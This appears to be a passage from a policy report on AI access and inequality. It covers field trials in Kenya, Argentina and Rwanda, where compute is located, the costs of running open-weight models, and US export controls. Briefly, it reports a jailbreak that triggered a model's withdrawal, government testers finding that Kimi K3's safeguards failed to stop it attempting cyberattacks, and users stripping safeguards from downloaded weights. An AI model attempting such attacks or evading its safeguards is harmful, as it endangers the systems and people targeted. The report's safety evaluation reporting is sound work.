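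On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made businesses that had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The gain is less certain because in the working paper it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), while the loss clearly was (p = 0.007).

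Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per person, but they followed different suggestions. Owners of weaker businesses more often cut prices or paid for advertising, while owners of stronger ones chose ideas that suited their situation, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe. This explanation is less certain than the main result because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what the owners wrote about their businesses. The median participant had a college degree, so these were not the least skilled people in Kenya.

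A more recent trial found the opposite pattern. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem in late 2025. Each participant read several documents and an email from an imaginary boss, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had help from an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

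Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. The assistant raised the more educated group's scores by 0.83 and the less educated group's by 1.24, which reduced the gap to 0.14, a quarter of its original size. In a follow-up without the assistant, the less educated participants who had used it still did slightly better than those who had not, but the gap between the education groups widened again to 0.20.

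The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. In Argentina, the documents contained everything needed for a good answer, and the assistant could write most of it. In Kenya, the owners had to choose among many plausible ideas, and their customers decided whether they had chosen well. Cruces and colleagues cite other research that fits this pattern. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, AI raised output by 15% on average, and by 30% or more among the less skilled. In research on more than 160,000 software developers, experienced developers gained most, perhaps because using generated code well takes judgement.

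AI may therefore narrow gaps in people's performance on well-defined tasks but widen them where people have to judge its advice. Neither trial shows how AI would affect incomes across a whole economy. Argentina is also much richer than Kenya, and the participants in Argentina had a computer. The AI adviser in Kenya ran on a model from 2023, and a newer one might give struggling owners advice that fits their business better.

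### Speech for people who cannot read

The 2021 DeepMind paper suggested that language technology could help people who cannot read or who have learning disabilities. Speech is the obvious way to do this, but it needs a model that understands spoken language, and low-resource languages are short of recordings as well as text.

In a pilot in rural Rwanda, the charity GiveDirectly offered a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT to 832 people who were receiving cash grants (GiveDirectly, 2026, *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*). They sent 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026, about 25 per person. They asked about sick children, market prices and quarrels at home, often late at night when no clinic or office was open. Many had not owned a smartphone before the pilot, so the fact that they hadn't used a chatbot earlier is weak evidence of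 whether they wanted one.

Voice messages were the natural way for people who read little to use the chatbot, but GiveDirectly found the voice feature slow and unreliable. It also found language models' Kinyarwanda inconsistent and often poor. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, the older Gemini 2.0 sorted Kinyarwanda texts by topic about as well as English ones, but that is much easier than holding a useful conversation. The chatbot also had far more information about Kigali than about the villages where people were asking, which better Kinyarwanda alone wouldn't fix.

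GiveDirectly has not yet measured whether the chatbot left anyone better off. It plans to compare people who receive only cash with people who receive cash and a chatbot.

The claim remains plausible for people with learning disabilities but is largely untested here. Neither the Kenyan nor the Argentine trial reports separate results for them, and everyone in the Argentine trial had finished secondary school. A dyslexic person who speaks English can already ask a chatbot to shorten a letter and read it aloud. A Kinyarwanda speaker with the same difficulty would depend on the voice feature that worked poorly in Rwanda.

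## Who controls the strongest models, and do open-weight releases widen access?

The business adviser in Kenya, the writing assistant in Argentina and the chatbot in rural Rwanda all ran on models from one American company, OpenAI. Their users needed a device and a connection but no powerful chips, because the models ran in data centres. This lets people use AI on a cheap phone, but it also lets the provider decide what the service costs, who may use it and how long it stays available.

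### Training a model and running it

Training a model takes far more compute than using it to write one token. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and writing one token takes about 2 × N. N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

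Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 44 trillion operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training the model took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for about 110 billion such answers. A health ministry might therefore be able to run a model for its clinics even if it could not train one.

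### Where the chips are

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. China's total is uncertain because of smuggling, which may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

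Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. They often build data centres abroad, so they also own some of the 18% of compute outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies rather than owning it. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

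A country doesn't need much of this hardware to use AI heavily. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranks the United States 24th by AI user share for the second half of 2025, at 28.3%, and puts New Zealand at 40.5%.

A country without compute lacks control over the language models it uses. It has to accept the provider's prices, which can rise. Its citizens' questions, including those about their health, pass through computers under another country's laws. The provider, or the provider's government, can cut off the service. Local researchers can't train a large model of their own, however well they know the language. In 2025, only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025).

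### What does it take to run an open-weight model?

Open weights remove some of an organisation's dependence on the developer. Once the organisation runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can't raise the price, read the messages or switch the model off. The licence may still forbid some uses, and the organisation needs hardware, electricity and somebody who can keep a server running.

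Memory is usually the main hardware problem, because a computer has to hold all the parameters in memory to answer at a reasonable speed. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold them |
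|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A good laptop |
| 235 billion (Qwen3) | 118 GB | Two data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight such chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The conversation itself takes up additional memory. Using only some of the parameters for each token saves processing but not memory, since the next token may need different ones. Tunguz (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters. Although the model is free to download, it is therefore far too large for a school or a small clinic to run.

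Smaller models are weaker, though they improve quickly. In September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index of capability, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. This helps people who own such a card, but in Malawi a suitable computer can easily cost more than a year's GDP per head.

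### Renting an open model

Most organisations can use open models without buying a server, because hosting firms run the models and charge by the token. One server can handle many customers, and the host doesn't have to recover the cost of training. Several firms can also offer the same model, which limits what any of them can charge. Mozilla records that in August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for low prices, raised its list prices for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Customers using an open-weight DeepSeek model could look for another host, an option that customers lack when OpenAI raises the price of a closed model.

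Developers can also benefit when other companies host their models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had outgrown its compute. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets the model spread on other companies' machines.

Open models are often cheaper, but the savings vary widely. Tunguz calculated that in July the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

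Cost per task is a better guide than price per token, because some models write far more tokens to complete the same task. In October, the Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, cost $2.11 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, about $5.90, but Kimi was slower and gave longer answers.

Some closed models are cheaper still. In a newer and more expensive set of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored 55 points, while Kimi scored 46. A customer who cares only about price and quality may do better with a closed model, but Kimi's open weights let the customer change hosts or run the model privately.

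### How far behind are the best open models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and by the newest estimate they are about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points by then. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

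The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI instead averages over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, which gives a lag of four months. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of estimates made from random resamples of the test results. Requiring the open model to score higher outright, which is close to Raschka's rule, gives a lag of six months. The gap may therefore have narrowed since the spring, but Raschka and Epoch AI use different indexes.

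Open models also seem to do worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports that Sridhar Ramaswamy, head of the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or the old tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, said the old ranking had rated them too highly.

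Part of the wider gap comes from testing different skills, though secrecy may also contribute. The revision also added a test of scientific work, on which the best closed model scored 63% and Kimi 34%. On one coding test, Kimi beat every closed model.

A delay of three to six months matters little to a shopkeeper who wants a letter written, but more to a software firm or research group whose competitors have the better model. The gap may also be wider in languages such as Quechua, in which Google's open-weight Gemma 4 did far worse than its closed Gemini model. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

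### Who uses open models?

DeepSeek has spread most in places where American products are weakest. Microsoft estimates that in the second half of 2025, DeepSeek's market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its share was low in North America and Europe, and in countries such as South Korea where people already had good alternatives. Use in Africa was an estimated two to four times as high as in other regions.

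Microsoft gives several reasons for DeepSeek's adoption. The chatbot is free and requires no credit card, and its licence lets developers adapt the model's weights. Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek in Africa, partly through telecom services. American services also face restrictions in some of DeepSeek's strongest markets.

These figures are better evidence for the appeal of a free chatbot than for open weights. Most people in Harare who use DeepSeek presumably open its app, which leaves DeepSeek in control of their data and their access. Microsoft's method relies on visits to AI services, so it would not count a hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own server. Market share is also a poor measure of how many people use AI, since half of a small market can be a small number of users.

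Evidence from developers is more direct but covers fewer of the people who lack access. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. The most common difficulty, which 27% named, was the cost of infrastructure. None of the eight regions in Mozilla's breakdown is in Africa.

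Open models are also popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. In August 2026, DeepSeek became the first open-model developer to receive the most requests there, and eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens had open weights. But serving a popular developer's OpenRouter traffic can take little computing. Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, estimated that a single rack of Nvidia servers costing $6–7 million could have handled nearly all of DeepSeek's OpenRouter traffic on October 27, according to VnExpress. OpenRouter is only part of the market, and large users may run the models themselves.

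### Access that money cannot buy

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services only in countries on their published lists, so a hospital elsewhere can't become a regular customer even if it can pay. Developers may also restrict a model to chosen partners or keep it for their own use. Epoch AI notes that leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

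On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

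Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

In early August, the Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. The government calls it voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only.

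The interruption was short for customers, but it showed that a company in Berlin or Nairobi could lose a service because of a decision in Washington, even if it had paid its bills and broken no rules. Transformer criticised the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and only after people had begun to rely on the model. A published standard that applied before release would still limit access, but it would give customers time to prepare.

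Trump's AI framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The US government can therefore delay an American company's closed model while anyone abroad can download a Chinese open model. Stratfor warns that this could help Chinese companies win foreign customers.

### Should developers release the weights?

The main argument for restrictions is that they protect people from misuse. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks on test systems. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also found that K3 was much less capable at such attacks than the strongest closed models. A company can correct a hosted model or block a user who abuses it, but it can't recall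 weights that people have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

Supporters of open release answer that defenders need capable models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can.

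Restrictions also favour approved users, most likely large organisations in rich countries. Others have to wait or depend on a foreign provider. How much they lose depends on the kind of restriction. A few months' delay for the strongest models gives defenders time to repair their software, and most people elsewhere lose little. A permanent ban on open weights would take away the models that no company or government can switch off.

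The case for holding back a closed model is stronger when open models are further behind. In October 2026, the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI. Holding back a closed model therefore gains some time, but not much if developers of open models soon catch up and release the weights.

Countries that rely on open models depend on developers continuing to release new ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese developers of open models will run into funding difficulties before their closed competitors do. If these developers stopped releasing weights, people could keep using the existing models, but those would fall steadily further behind.

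### Building models locally

Some organisations have built models for people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is developing speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. According to Mozilla, the broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. It aims to make the technology useful to Māori speakers without giving their recordings to everyone.

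Mozilla also gives a working example of what the World Bank calls Small AI. Farmers in East Africa can use a model on their phone to diagnose a cassava leaf, even without a signal. Such a model does only one job and can't replace a general chatbot.

Training a general language model takes a lot of compute, which a government can provide. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Researchers elsewhere can download the model and study how it was made, but they would need a supercomputer of their own to train a similar one. Most companies release less than the Swiss consortium did. Mozilla checked 16 notable open models and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.
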